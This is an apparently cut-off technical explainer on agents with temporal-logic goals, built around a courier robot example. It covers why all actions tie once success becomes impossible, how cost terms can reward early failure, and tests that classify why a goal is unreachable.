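# What agents with temporal-logic goals do when success is impossible

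## Temporal-logic goals and the strategies that pursue them

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating how events should unfold over time, for example that one event must come before another, or that something must never happen or must keep happening. Engineers use it to set goals for robots and other agents, and they usually program the agent to choose the actions most likely to achieve the goal. This rule gives the agent no guidance once the chance of success is zero. In *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes give the example of a robot that has to check every office in a building and finds some of the doors closed. The robot can't complete the task whatever it does, so it has no reason to check the other offices rather than stand still or drive in circles, even though the people who sent it would still like those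 offices checked.

### The language

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to specify how programs should behave. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements such as "the door is locked" that are true or false at any given step. The usual connectives join them (¬ for not, ∧ for and, → for if-then), and four temporal operators relate one step to later ones:

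- Next (○): "○ lit" holds if the lift button is lit one step from now.
- Eventually (F): "F posted" holds if somebody posts the letter sooner or later, with no deadline.
- Always (G): "G locked" holds if the medicine cabinet is locked now and at every later step.
- Until (U): "down U passed" holds if the barrier at a level crossing stays down until the train has passed, and the train does pass.

A barrier that stays down for ever in front of an empty track does not satisfy the last formula. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ holds at step i when φ₂ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ₁ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) derives two of the other operators from U, defining F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ. Operators can also nest, as in "G F charged", which requires the robot to be charged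 again and again, for ever. In the paper's running example, a single formula requires a robot to survey the kitchen periodically, go to the meeting room straight after every kitchen visit, recharge from time to time, stay within wifi range and keep off the epoxy floor.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but most tasks end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined LTLf, which applies the same operators to finite runs. This changes what some formulas mean. "Next p" is false at the last step for any p, because there is no next step. On an infinite run, "G F watered" means that the plants are watered again and again forever, but on a finite run it is true exactly when "watered" holds at the last step. "G (ring → F answered)" means in both cases that every ring gets an answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built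 on large language models, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in their verification and uses LTLf for finite plans.

LTLf requires a rule for when a run ends. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) count a run as a success if any initial part of it satisfies the formula, as though the agent could declare the job complete at that point. This suits tasks the agent has to complete but works badly for pure prohibitions, because a waiter robot with the goal "G ¬spilled" could declare success at the first step, before picking up a cup.

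### A courier with two parcels

A courier robot has to deliver one parcel to room A and one to room B. It must keep out of corridor X, which leads to a fire exit, until it has made both deliveries. With a for "the robot delivers to A", b for "the robot delivers to B" and x for "the robot is in corridor X", the goal is

(¬x U a) ∧ (¬x U b).

Each half of the formula requires a delivery and requires the robot to stay out of X until that delivery is made. After the second delivery, the robot may go anywhere. A finite prefix of a run is enough to establish success, so the formula can be read either as LTL or, following Wells and colleagues, as LTLf. Each door is open with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The robot can detect whether a door is open only when it gets there, and a shut door stays shut. The robot's movements never fail.

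This is a smaller version of Lacerda and colleagues' test case, in which a robot had to visit three of the six rooms on an office floor and avoid a spot where it might block a fire exit.

The standard model for such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including a start state, and a set of actions. For every state s and every action available there, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, action) of landing in each state s′. A label on each state lists the atomic propositions that hold in it. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. For the courier, a state records where the robot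 is and what it knows about each door (unknown, open or shut).

A history is the finite sequence of states and actions so far. A strategy, which many papers call a policy, gives the agent's next action for every history. The current state alone may not be enough to choose the right action. The courier in the hall between the two rooms should turn one way if A is still waiting and the other way if B is, but its position is the same in both cases. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that the best strategy for an LTL goal in general depends on the history.

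Once the strategy is fixed, only chance determines the run. A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The average score under a strategy is its satisfaction probability, and an optimal strategy maximizes this probability. This is still the standard objective. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from temporal-logic specifications by trial and error, defines an optimal policy this way.

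### From formula to automaton

To find an optimal strategy, a program needs a compact record of how far a history has got with the formula. A finite automaton provides one. It has finitely many states and moves between them according to which propositions are true at each step. The courier's automaton has five:

- Nothing delivered, the starting state. A delivery to A leads to "A only", a delivery to B to "B only", and entering corridor X to "violated".
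- A only. A delivery to B leads to "done", entering X to "violated".
- B only. A delivery to A leads to "done", entering X to "violated".
- Done. Both parcels have arrived, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
- Violated. The robot entered X too early, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

At any other step the automaton stays where it is.

Formulas such as "G F charged" need a different rule for success, because no finite part of a run can show whether they hold. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. These automata can be exponentially larger than the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that in practice they are usually much smaller than that. When outcomes are uncertain, the automaton generally also has to be deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger again.

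A product model combines the MDP, which describes only the courier's surroundings, with the automaton, which tracks only the task. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a world state and an automaton state. An action changes s according to the MDP's probabilities, and the label of the new world state then determines the next q. "In the hall with nothing delivered" and "in the hall with A delivered" are therefore different states, so the strategy can determine the courier's progress from the current pair without using the history. The courier satisfies the formula by reaching any pair that contains "done".

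Write V(s, q) for the highest probability of getting there. It is 1 at "done", 0 at "violated", and elsewhere it obeys

V(s, q) = max over actions of Σ P(s′ | s, action) · V(s′, q′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and q′ is the automaton state that follows. Value iteration, the usual method, starts with 1 at "done" and 0 everywhere else and applies the equation again and again, so that the numbers climb towards the true ones. For the courier they come out at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start. The value rises to 0.9 after the first delivery. It falls to 0 when the robot finds a shut door.

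Lacerda and colleagues obtained a probability of 0.729 for their three rooms, which is 0.9 cubed. The direct route between two points on their map had a 0.2 risk of ending at the forbidden spot, so the computed strategy took a slower detour. Even small buildings can require large models. Each of the six doors could be unknown, open or closed, which brought the MDP to 10,206 states, and the product had 21,222 even after trimming.

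All this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Having to learn them makes the problem harder, as *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows with the goal of staying in a good state for ever. Suppose one action keeps the agent there with probability 1 at each step and another with probability 0.9999. Repeating the first is certain to succeed and repeating the second is certain to fail eventually, but no fixed number of trials is enough to tell 1 from every number just below it. Yang and colleagues proved the general result that a learner with no prior knowledge of its environment can be guaranteed to behave near-optimally only for formulas that are decided within a fixed number of steps. The courier's formula sets no deadline, so the courier would need some prior knowledge, such as a map, to have that guarantee.

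### Chance or an opponent

Designers may not know the figure of 0.9, only that a door may be shut. The usual tool is then reactive synthesis, which treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, each side controls some of the variables and the two take turns setting them. The environment's strategy gives its next move for every history of the agent's moves. An agent strategy and an environment strategy together produce exactly one run. An agent strategy enforces the goal if that run satisfies the formula for every environment strategy, and the goal is enforceable if the agent has such a strategy.

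The opponent is a modelling device. Whoever locked room A meant the courier no harm, but a guarantee that holds against the worst behaviour also holds against any other.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to solve the game for LTLf by working backwards. The procedure starts with the accepting states of the automaton and repeatedly adds every state in which the agent has a move that leads into the set whatever the environment does. It stops when there are no more states to add. The agent can enforce the goal from exactly the states in the final set. Like the equation for V, this procedure uses the best action, but it uses the worst outcome instead of the average one.

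The two models can lead to very different results for the same building. If each door is open with probability 0.9, the MDP yields a route that succeeds with probability 0.81. Without probabilities, the environment can keep a door shut, so the agent cannot enforce the goal. Standard synthesis then reports that the specification is unrealisable and returns no strategy. Aminof and colleagues call this giving up, and propose looking instead for a best-effort strategy, one that never needlessly spoils the agent's chances. Cao and colleagues also find the all-or-nothing approach too restrictive, since real environments are rarely fully adversarial. The stochastic games that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe can model worlds that contain both chance and adversaries.

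These methods handle two variants of the courier's building poorly. In the first, door A is permanently shut. No run can contain a delivery to A, so the satisfaction probability is 0 under every strategy, and the agent loses the game from the start. In the second, door A is shut when the robot arrives, but a colleague may open it, with unknown probability. An MDP requires a value for that probability. A game can instead model the colleague's action as a move of the environment, but because the colleague may never come, the robot cannot enforce the goal even if door B is open. Success is still possible, though, and waiting outside room A preserves that possibility in a way that being in corridor X does not.

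### Why designers moved away from summed rewards

Most agents that learn by trial and error use rewards instead of formulas. The designer assigns numbers to states or actions, and the agent maximises their expected sum, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the designer gave the courier points for each parcel, a shut door would matter less, so there has to be a good reason to prefer a formula.

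Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward function must both specify the task and guide the learning. For a warehouse robot, the designer has to decide how many points a delivered box is worth relative to a collision. The formula "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" needs no such weighting. Some tasks can't be expressed as rewards on states and actions at all. If a robot has to go somewhere and come back, the right reward for a step in the corridor depends on which leg of the trip it is on, which can't be determined from its position.

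Discounting can also change the task. In an example from the same tutorial, the first of two actions reaches the target at once with probability one half and otherwise never. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small chance ε of reaching the target at each step. The second action is certain to reach the target eventually, so it is the right choice for the goal "eventually at the target". But if the agent is instead rewarded for being at the target, then for any discount factor, the first action earns more discounted reward when ε is small enough.

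Littman and colleagues constructed a case in which no penalty produces the wanted behaviour. The goal, ¬b U g, is to reach g without first hitting a bad state b, such as a collision with a table. The agent has two actions, the first of which passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches g. The second leads safely to g with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there for ever. Only the second action can satisfy the formula, so it is better for every p below 1.

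Now try to get the same choice out of rewards, with +1 for reaching the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and γ = 0.8. The first action is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. The second is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, because an endless stay in the bad state costs 0.8r/(1 − 0.8) = 4r. The second comes out ahead when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left-hand side is −0.5r, which is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. A harsher penalty makes matters worse because the agent incurs it once on the first route but repeatedly in the trap. Littman and colleagues note in a footnote that the inequality does hold if r is below −24/50, which means rewarding the agent with more than 0.48 for every step it spends bumping into things. They expect that to cause other problems.

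The example shows a problem with rewards that depend only on the current state. Littman and colleagues explain that adding memory solves it. If the model also records whether the agent has already hit a bad state, the designer can penalise only the first hit. The product of world and automaton contains this kind of record. For tasks with a fixed horizon of H steps, Jothimurugan and colleagues show that a reward of 1 after step H if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise, reproduces the goal exactly. Under both approaches, the whole run either passes or fails, so a run with one collision on the way to g is as bad as a run with a thousand.

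## Why every action ties when success is impossible

The courier arrives at room A carrying both parcels and finds the door permanently shut. It could wait there, take the other parcel to B, drive back to the start or turn into corridor X. The equation for V gives all four options the value 0. This tie does not depend on the layout of the building, and the proof takes two lines.

Take any strategy σ and any history h. Let p(σ, h) be the probability that the run satisfies the goal, given that it began with h and the agent follows σ from then on, and let V(h) be the highest such probability over all strategies. Probabilities are never negative and no strategy beats the best one, so

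0 ≤ p(σ, h) ≤ V(h).

If V(h) = 0, then p(σ, h) = 0 for every σ.

A zero-value state is one from which no strategy has a positive probability of satisfying the goal. No action can lead from there to a state of positive value, because an action with some chance of doing so would itself have positive value. All actions and strategies therefore tie for the rest of the run. The same proof applies whether the agent made the goal impossible by breaking a rule or someone else did by locking a door, although a designer will want to know which happened.

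### Optimality from the start does not help

A designer might still expect a strategy that is optimal from the start to behave sensibly everywhere. To see why it need not, divide the runs under σ into those that reach a zero-value state and those that never do. For each run that reaches one, let h be the history up to the first arrival. Then

p(σ, start) = P(success without ever reaching a zero-value state) + Σ P(h) · p(σ, h),

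where the sum runs over all such histories h. Every term of the sum is 0 because of the tie. What remains depends only on what σ does before it reaches a zero-value state. The designer can rewrite everything σ does afterwards, in any way at all, without changing the overall satisfaction probability. The courier's 0.81 comes entirely from runs in which both doors are open, and an optimal strategy may do anything after it finds a shut one.

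Every action still ties under a stricter definition of optimality. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, calls a strategy optimal only if it maximises the probability of winning from every state, including states it would never normally reach. This rules out strategies that waste a chance of winning after an unlikely detour. In a zero-value state, however, the maximum probability is 0, and every strategy attains it.

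Strategies also tie in the game model, where the environment is an opponent. If a strategy scores 1 when it wins against every behaviour of the environment and 0 otherwise, the two-line proof applies unchanged. Faella points out that the classical definition of a winning strategy places no requirements on the agent in a state where it cannot force a win, so all strategies count as equivalent there. This tie covers more states than the probabilistic one, including the building where a colleague may or may not come to open door A, even though the courier can still succeed there.

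Theories of learning inherit the problem. A common yardstick for a learner is its regret, which for K attempts is

R(K) = Σ (v* − vₖ),

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ the one that the learner's strategy achieves in attempt k. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an algorithm for LTL goals whose average regret per attempt shrinks to 0. They assume that v* is positive and remark that this costs no generality, since any learning algorithm has zero regret when v* is 0. That is correct, and it shows how little the yardstick measures in this case. If door A is permanently shut, a learner that drives into corridor X on each of a thousand attempts has a total regret of 0. In the ordinary building the same behaviour would cost it 810. Majumdar and colleagues propose to end training once the average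 regret is small enough, and with door A shut it is already small enough before the learner has learned anything.

### What the agent then does

An objective that ranks all actions equally permits any of them. The robot must still act at the next step, and its choice depends on details that nobody intended as preferences.

One such detail is the order in which a program lists the actions. The program has to turn the numbers from value iteration into a strategy. A simple way is to go through the actions in order, keep the best so far and replace it only when a later one scores strictly higher. In a zero-value state every action scores 0, so the program keeps the first. If "enter X" is at the top of the list in the courier's model, the courier enters X whenever it finds a shut door. If the programmer wrote "at least as high" instead of "strictly higher", the program picks the last action on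 the list. Rounding errors don't break the tie, because value iteration starts these states at 0 and only adds zeros.

Ties also occur in states with positive value, but there the programmer has to handle them. The courier has no deadline, so at the start "wait" and "go to A" both have the value 0.81. A strategy that always waits never delivers anything, so a solver that returned it would be wrong. In a zero-value state, no choice lowers the satisfaction probability, so checking that probability cannot reveal a bad choice.

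The documentation of existing tools supports this. PRISM is a widely used probabilistic model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities and optimal strategies for models such as MDPs. *Strategies*, a part of its manual, describes an output format that lists one action for each state, in lines such as "(0,0):east". It also describes a correctness test that applies the strategy to the model, recomputes the probability and compares the two results. A courier that heads for corridor X after every shut door passes this test, because it achieves a satisfaction probability of 0.81. If a strategy's choice in some reachable state is undefined for an unknown reason, the test uses the first choice and prints a warning, whereas exporting the same strategy would produce an error.

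Storm is another model checker of this kind. *Working with Schedulers*, a tutorial for its Python interface, stormpy, prints a complete strategy for a model in which two processes try to agree by tossing coins. The listing gives the number of one choice, 0 or 1, for each of 272 states. The example minimises the probability that both processes finish with their coins at 1. In state 128 they have already finished with both coins at 0, so that event can no longer happen, which is a good outcome in this example. The state still has a numbered choice, and nothing in the list distinguishes choices that matter from those that don't. Storm's code reference includes a way to create an undefined choice, but the tutorial's strategy is fully defined.

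### Networks that never trained past failure

Agents that learn with neural networks rarely produce exactly tied value estimates, but the differences between the estimates may mean nothing.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained networks to carry out temporal-logic tasks that did not appear in training. Each training task was a sequence of things to reach, with things to avoid on the way to each. An agent received a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for hitting something it had to avoid, and 0 for every other step. Completion and violation both ended the episode, so training on a task never included a step after a violation of that task.

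A real robot keeps acting after it violates its formula. In DeepLTL, the program uses the formula's automaton to find every route to success, picks the one with the highest estimated value and passes it to the network as an instruction. A violated formula has no such routes, so the robot's behaviour depends on how the programmer handled an empty list. If the program kept the last instruction, the network would be choosing actions with weights trained only on other situations.

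A courier trained in this way would still receive the instruction to reach A and avoid X when the door is shut, because the automaton still contains a route through A. Entering X would be worth −1 and everything else at most 0, so the courier would have a reason to stay out. That reason comes from the training reward, since the satisfaction probability is 0 whether or not the courier enters X. Waiting at the door, wandering about and delivering the parcel to B all have the same true value, so any preference the network shows among them is an estimation error or a habit from tasks it could complete.

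The usual performance measures do not show what an agent does once success is impossible. On six complex tasks in a simulated world of coloured zones, Jackermeier and Abate report success rates between 90% and 98% and the average number of steps to completion. A robot that stopped in the remaining runs would have the same scores as one that drove through every forbidden zone.

### How a cost term can reward early failure

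Designers often add a small penalty for time or energy so that the robot takes the shorter of two equally reliable routes. In a zero-value state, only this penalty distinguishes the actions, so the robot chooses whichever action has the smallest penalty. Usually that means stopping where it is, which is a nuisance if it is in a doorway.

The problem is worse when cost accumulates only until the task ends. Lacerda and colleagues warn that if reaching a state where the formula is unsatisfiable has a lower cost than completing the task, an agent that only minimises cost will try to make the task fail as soon as possible. Suppose that corridor X is one minute from the courier's starting point and the two deliveries take at least ten. Driving straight into X ends the task after one minute, so it has the lowest cost.

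A partial repair is to maximise the probability of success first and minimise cost only among the strategies that achieve that maximum. The courier can then no longer start by driving into X, because it would give up its 0.81 chance of success. But if the designer stops the clock only when the automaton reaches "done" or "violated", the incentive to enter X returns at the first shut door. "Done" is then out of reach, so the automaton stays in its current state and the minutes add up for ever unless the courier enters X. A strategy that is optimal by this two-step standard therefore breaks the fire-exit rule after every shut door, although it would have no reason to if time were free.

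Lacerda and colleagues keep the expected cost finite by counting it only until the robot can make no further progress towards the formula. They remove all actions and costs from such states in their model, so the computed strategy ends there, and whatever other software runs on the robot determines its next move. They also rank progress above cost, which matters for comparing failures.

Averages can hide the same incentive. In their three-room test, the expected time was 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed runs. A robot that finds doors closed has less ground to cover, so failures make the overall average look better. If the robot failed twice as often and the averages for successful and failed runs stayed the same, the overall average would drop to 9.8 minutes. Optimising the average for successful runs alone doesn't fix this, because a strategy can improve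 that figure by abandoning slow runs. Lacerda and colleagues note that minimising the expected cost of successful runs gives no guarantee about how many runs succeed.

### Summed rewards can keep actions apart

An agent that maximises a sum of rewards may still have something to gain or lose after a failure. Suppose the courier gets 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 for every step in corridor X, with a discount factor of 0.9. Door A is shut, and room B is four steps away. Going to B is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 5.9 points, where the first 0.9 is the chance that B's door is open. Waiting for ever is worth 0. If the courier has already strayed into X, it loses 1 point by leaving after one step and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points by staying for ever. The two are equal under the formula, because a single step in X violates it as fully as a permanent stay.

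A penalty that recurs at every step caused trouble in Littman and colleagues' example of the robot and the table. After a first collision, however, that penalty is useful because it gives the agent a reason to back away. Their remedy was to penalise only the first collision, which matches the formula better but brings back the tie. Giving a single reward at the end of the run for satisfying the formula also produces a tie, as does using a simulator that stops at the first violation.

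A sum of rewards doesn't guarantee good behaviour after a failure either. With the numbers above, the courier goes to room B because the designer put a value on a single parcel. If the courier loses a point for every step until the episode ends, and a violation ends the episode, the sum can favour failing early, as Lacerda and colleagues' cost does.

### Finding the worst optimal strategy

A designer can measure how much a formula leaves open before building anything. The method is to search the optimal strategies for the one that behaves worst. For the courier, the question is:

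Among all strategies with a satisfaction probability of 0.81, what is the highest probability of entering X before both deliveries?

The answer can't exceed 0.19, because a run that enters X too early is a failure and only 0.19 of the runs fail. A simple strategy reaches this limit. The courier goes to A. If the door is shut (probability 0.1), it drives into X. Otherwise it delivers the parcel and goes to B, and if that door is shut (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), it drives into X with the second parcel still on board. The two probabilities add up to 0.19, so this courier breaks the rule every time it fails, and it is still optimal.

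It also helps to compute the lowest probability, which is 0 here because the courier can stay out of X after finding a shut door. The range from 0 to 0.19 shows how much the objective leaves to chance and programming habits. If the two numbers had been equal, the formula would have fixed the probability. The test doesn't predict what a particular robot will do, but it shows what no proof of optimality can rule out.

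The same two strategies also differ in how many parcels arrive. The rule-breaking courier gives up at the first shut door, so it delivers nothing in 10% of runs. A courier that tries the other door delivers nothing only when both are shut, which happens in 1% of runs.

Constrained queries, which Lacerda and colleagues used, can answer this kind of question. They maximise one quantity over all strategies that keep the probability of reaching some set of states at or above a threshold p. For the courier's test, the designer maximises the probability of reaching "violated" while keeping the probability of reaching "done" at or above 0.81. The threshold has to be the computed maximum probability of reaching "done". At 0.8, a strategy could succeed slightly less often and enter X more often, and the answer would rise to 0.2.

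Constrained queries are slower than ordinary ones. In the three-room test, computing the maximum probability took about a second, and the two constrained queries then took 305 and 227 seconds. These times are acceptable for a check before deployment, but larger buildings would take longer.

The model must also include the actions that are available after success has become impossible. In the trimmed model of Lacerda and colleagues, a robot that has delivered to A and then finds B shut has no actions left, since it can make no more progress. With such a model, the courier's test would give 0.10 instead of 0.19, because it would miss every run in which only the second door is shut. Actions also tie after success, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them then either.

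### Lost positions in chess and Go

Chess endgames show what a program does when its objective no longer distinguishes between its options. Endgame tables store the result of every position with only a few pieces left, worked out backwards from checkmate. Some record only whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with best play. For a player in a lost position, every legal move leads to another lost position, so such a table gives a program that relies on it no basis for choosing between them. A program playing a lone king against king and queen may allow mate on the next move when it could have held out for nine more. Tables that record the distance to mate, such as those Eugene Nalimov built in the late 1990s, let the losing side pick the longest defence.

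The winning side needs the distance too. If it knows only that a position is won, it can keep moving between won positions without ever giving mate, just as a courier can wait in the hall and keep its 0.81. The Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man released in 2013, store the results in one set of files and the distance to the next capture or pawn move in another, so a program can look up both.

A results-only table rates every move in a lost position exactly the same, because each one loses against perfect play. But a human opponent may still blunder, so Faella's point about losing states applies here too: the table treats all defences as equivalent even though some are much more likely to save the game. Choosing the move with the longest distance to mate only partly solves this, because the longest defence is not always the one an opponent finds hardest to beat.

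The case of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is different, though it is often mentioned in this context. In the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 13 March 2016, Lee played an unexpected wedge at move 78. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote afterwards that the program's value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the figure dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that professional commentators regarded as plain mistakes, and resigned after move 180.

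AlphaGo maximised its estimated probability of winning and gave no credit for losing by a smaller margin. That resembles the courier's all-or-nothing goal, but AlphaGo's estimates had not reached zero. According to DeepMind's paper in *Nature* from the same year, AlphaGo resigned when its estimate fell below 10%. If a similar rule applied in Seoul, the estimate stayed above the cutoff for most of the ninety or so moves after the drop. AlphaGo was still ranking its moves, and a move that loses points against a good reply can rank highest if it wins the game against a bad one.

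A near-zero chance of success therefore leads to different behaviour from a true tie. Suppose that a colleague has a 0.001 chance of coming to open door A if the courier waits there, and a 0.0009 chance if it delivers to B first. The courier waits, perhaps all night, to raise its chance of success by one in ten thousand, and a cost term or rule that applies only when options tie never takes effect. A solver can tell the two situations apart exactly in a model with known probabilities, but an agent that learns from experience can't, because even a thousand failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success probability of about 0.3%.

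## Working out why success is impossible

Value iteration gives 0 for a courier that has strayed into corridor X and also for a courier outside a room that somebody has locked for good. A key would help at the locked door, but nothing can help once the robot has broken the rule. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints*, call a task infeasible if its satisfaction probability is 0 under every strategy, which puts both couriers in the same class. To choose a remedy, a designer needs a finer division into four cases:

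- Violated: the run has already broken the formula. The courier entered X before making both deliveries.
- Blocked: the formula is still open, but the world no longer allows the agent to meet it. Door A is shut for good and the parcel for A is still on board.
- Measure-zero: some continuations satisfy the goal, but their total probability is 0 under every strategy. An agent has to stay in a good state for ever and may slip out of it at any step.
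- Pending: the agent cannot guarantee success, but the environment may still make it possible. A colleague may come and open door A.

The tests below are ordered by how much information they need, starting with the least. The designer stops at the first one that gives an answer.

### Violated: search the automaton

The test for a violation doesn't depend on the building. A program starts from the current automaton state and follows every path of arrows. If no path reaches an accepting state, the formula is violated. For the courier, the accepting state "done" can be reached from "nothing delivered", "A only" and "B only", but not from "violated".

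*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent violation, which this search detects, from current violation, where the run so far doesn't satisfy the formula but a continuation of it might. A courier on its way to room A is in current violation, which isn't a problem.

A formula can also become impossible to satisfy without any single event violating it. In an example from the same paper, a number must increase at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the number has increased at every step and can keep increasing, but it can no longer equal 2. An ordinary automaton search misses this because it treats "the number increased" and "the number is 2" as unrelated propositions. Winkler and colleagues add that no algorithm can decide such questions for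 every formula with arithmetic. The courier's formula contains only true-or-false propositions, so the search is exact.

For long formulas the automaton may be too large to build. The alternative is progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into whatever still has to happen. A delivery to A turns (¬x U a) ∧ (¬x U b) into ¬x U b, and entering X before that delivery turns the whole formula into "false". After each rewrite, a program checks whether any continuation could satisfy the new formula. In tests on formulas without arithmetic, Winkler and colleagues found that progression handled 18% more cases than the automaton method but took about twice as long on cases both could handle. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more.

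Some goals, such as "G F charged", never reach this class. No finite history can violate this goal, because the robot could still start charging regularly later. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes a monitor that predicts whether such formulas will hold and attaches a confidence score, instead of reporting "inconclusive" for ever. To show that such a goal is impossible, the designer needs a model of the world.

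### Blocked: search the product with every move free

The next search runs on the product of world and automaton. The program now chooses both the robot's actions and their outcomes, such as whether a door opens. For the courier, it looks for a path to "done". For a goal on infinite runs, it looks for a path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle, so that the run can keep returning there forever. If no such path exists, no strategy can satisfy the goal.

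With door A permanently shut, this search finds no path to "done". The automaton search found one, so the obstacle must be in the building.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies this kind of test to a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover should visit five waypoints, but it must return to the entrance and abort if it gets an orange or red radiation reading. If it gets a red reading with waypoints still unvisited, the monitor immediately reports that the rover cannot visit all five. The paper suggests passing this verdict to a human operator or a replanning program.

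In that model, though, the rover's own rules cause the obstruction. The rover could physically drive on to the next waypoint, and the goal is out of reach only if it obeys its instructions. A designer who wants to know whether the building itself blocks the goal should therefore model every action the robot can perform. Comparing the two models shows whether to change the building, for example by unlocking a door, or to revise the program.

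### Measure-zero: look for accepting end components

Littman and colleagues' earlier example of staying in a good state for ever also shows how a goal can be possible and still have probability 0. Suppose one action keeps the agent in the good state with probability 0.999 at each step, and the other with probability 0.5. The model allows a run that never leaves the good state, and such a run satisfies the formula. But the probability of staying there for n steps is at most 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. The agent therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, however it chooses between the two actions.

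The agent stays in the good state for 1,000 steps on average with the better action and 2 with the worse one. If it always uses the better action, it has a 37% chance of still being there after 1,000 steps, compared with less than one in 10³⁰¹ if it always uses the worse one. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability is still indifferent between the two actions.

The search with free moves can't detect this, because it finds the lucky run. The right test uses end components. An end component is a set of product states, together with some of the actions available in them, that meets two conditions:

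- No outcome of these actions leads out of the set.
- Using only these actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

Once inside an end component, the agent can stay there forever and, with probability 1, visit every state in it infinitely often. An end component is accepting if doing this satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. For a Büchi automaton, this means that the component contains an accepting state. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that the satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. This probability is 0 exactly when no path leads to an accepting end component.

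To find these components, a program splits the product into parts whose states can all reach one another. It deletes every action that might lead out of its part, then every state with no actions left, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the two-action example, both actions might lead out of the good state, so the program deletes them and then the state. Only the bad state remains, where the formula is already violated.

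Any open-ended task with a constant risk of breakdown belongs to this class. Cai and colleagues describe a robot that must keep visiting two bases on a map where a cell may contain an obstacle with probability 0.5. Suppose that every route to one base crosses such a cell. If the obstacle's presence is randomly fixed at the start, as with the courier's doors, the robot may succeed with probability 0.5. If it is redrawn at every crossing, the probability of n safe crossings is 0.5ⁿ, and the probability of visiting both bases forever is 0.

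The courier's goal can't be in this class, because the courier can complete it in finite time. Suppose a path of n steps leads from its current state to "done", and the smallest positive transition probability in the model is p_min. If the courier takes the actions on this path, it arrives with probability at least p_minⁿ, which may be small but is not 0. The path need not be longer than the number of states, since any loop can be removed. In a finite model, a finite-time goal is therefore either impossible or has a positive probability. The argument fails for infinite runs, because a product of infinitely many factors of 0.999 is 0. It also fails in continuous models, where a robot may have probability 0 of stopping exactly two metres from a wall.

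*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) explains that the set of states that reach a target with probability 0 depends only on which transitions are possible, so the exact probabilities don't matter here. Searching the graph is also safer than looking for zeros in the output of value iteration. A path of 110 steps, each with probability 0.001, has probability 10⁻³³⁰, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to 0.

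### Pending: solve the game

The remaining test needs no probabilities. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026), a planner for actions with several possible outcomes, computes two regions of states. It finds the strong region, from which the agent can enforce the goal, with the backward procedure for solving games described earlier. It finds the weak region with the same procedure but a looser rule, which adds a state if some action there has at least one outcome already in the region. States in the weak region but outside the strong one are pending, and states outside both are dead. Goals on infinite runs require a more elaborate version of the procedure.

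Suppose the courier has delivered to B and is waiting outside room A, where a colleague may open the door. The goal is pending in this state. If the door opens, the courier can deliver, so the state belongs to the weak region. If the door stays shut, the courier remains in the same state, so the strong region never grows to include it.

There can be too many states to list, since 30 doors alone have more than a billion combinations of open and shut. FONDANT avoids listing them all because its actions can require facts to be true but never false. Any plan that works in one state therefore also works in a state where the same facts and others are true. The planner stores only the states with the fewest true facts and uses each to represent every state that has those facts and more.

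### How the classes fit together

Call a state dead if it is violated or blocked. When the MDP and the game allow the same actions and outcomes, the classes are nested:

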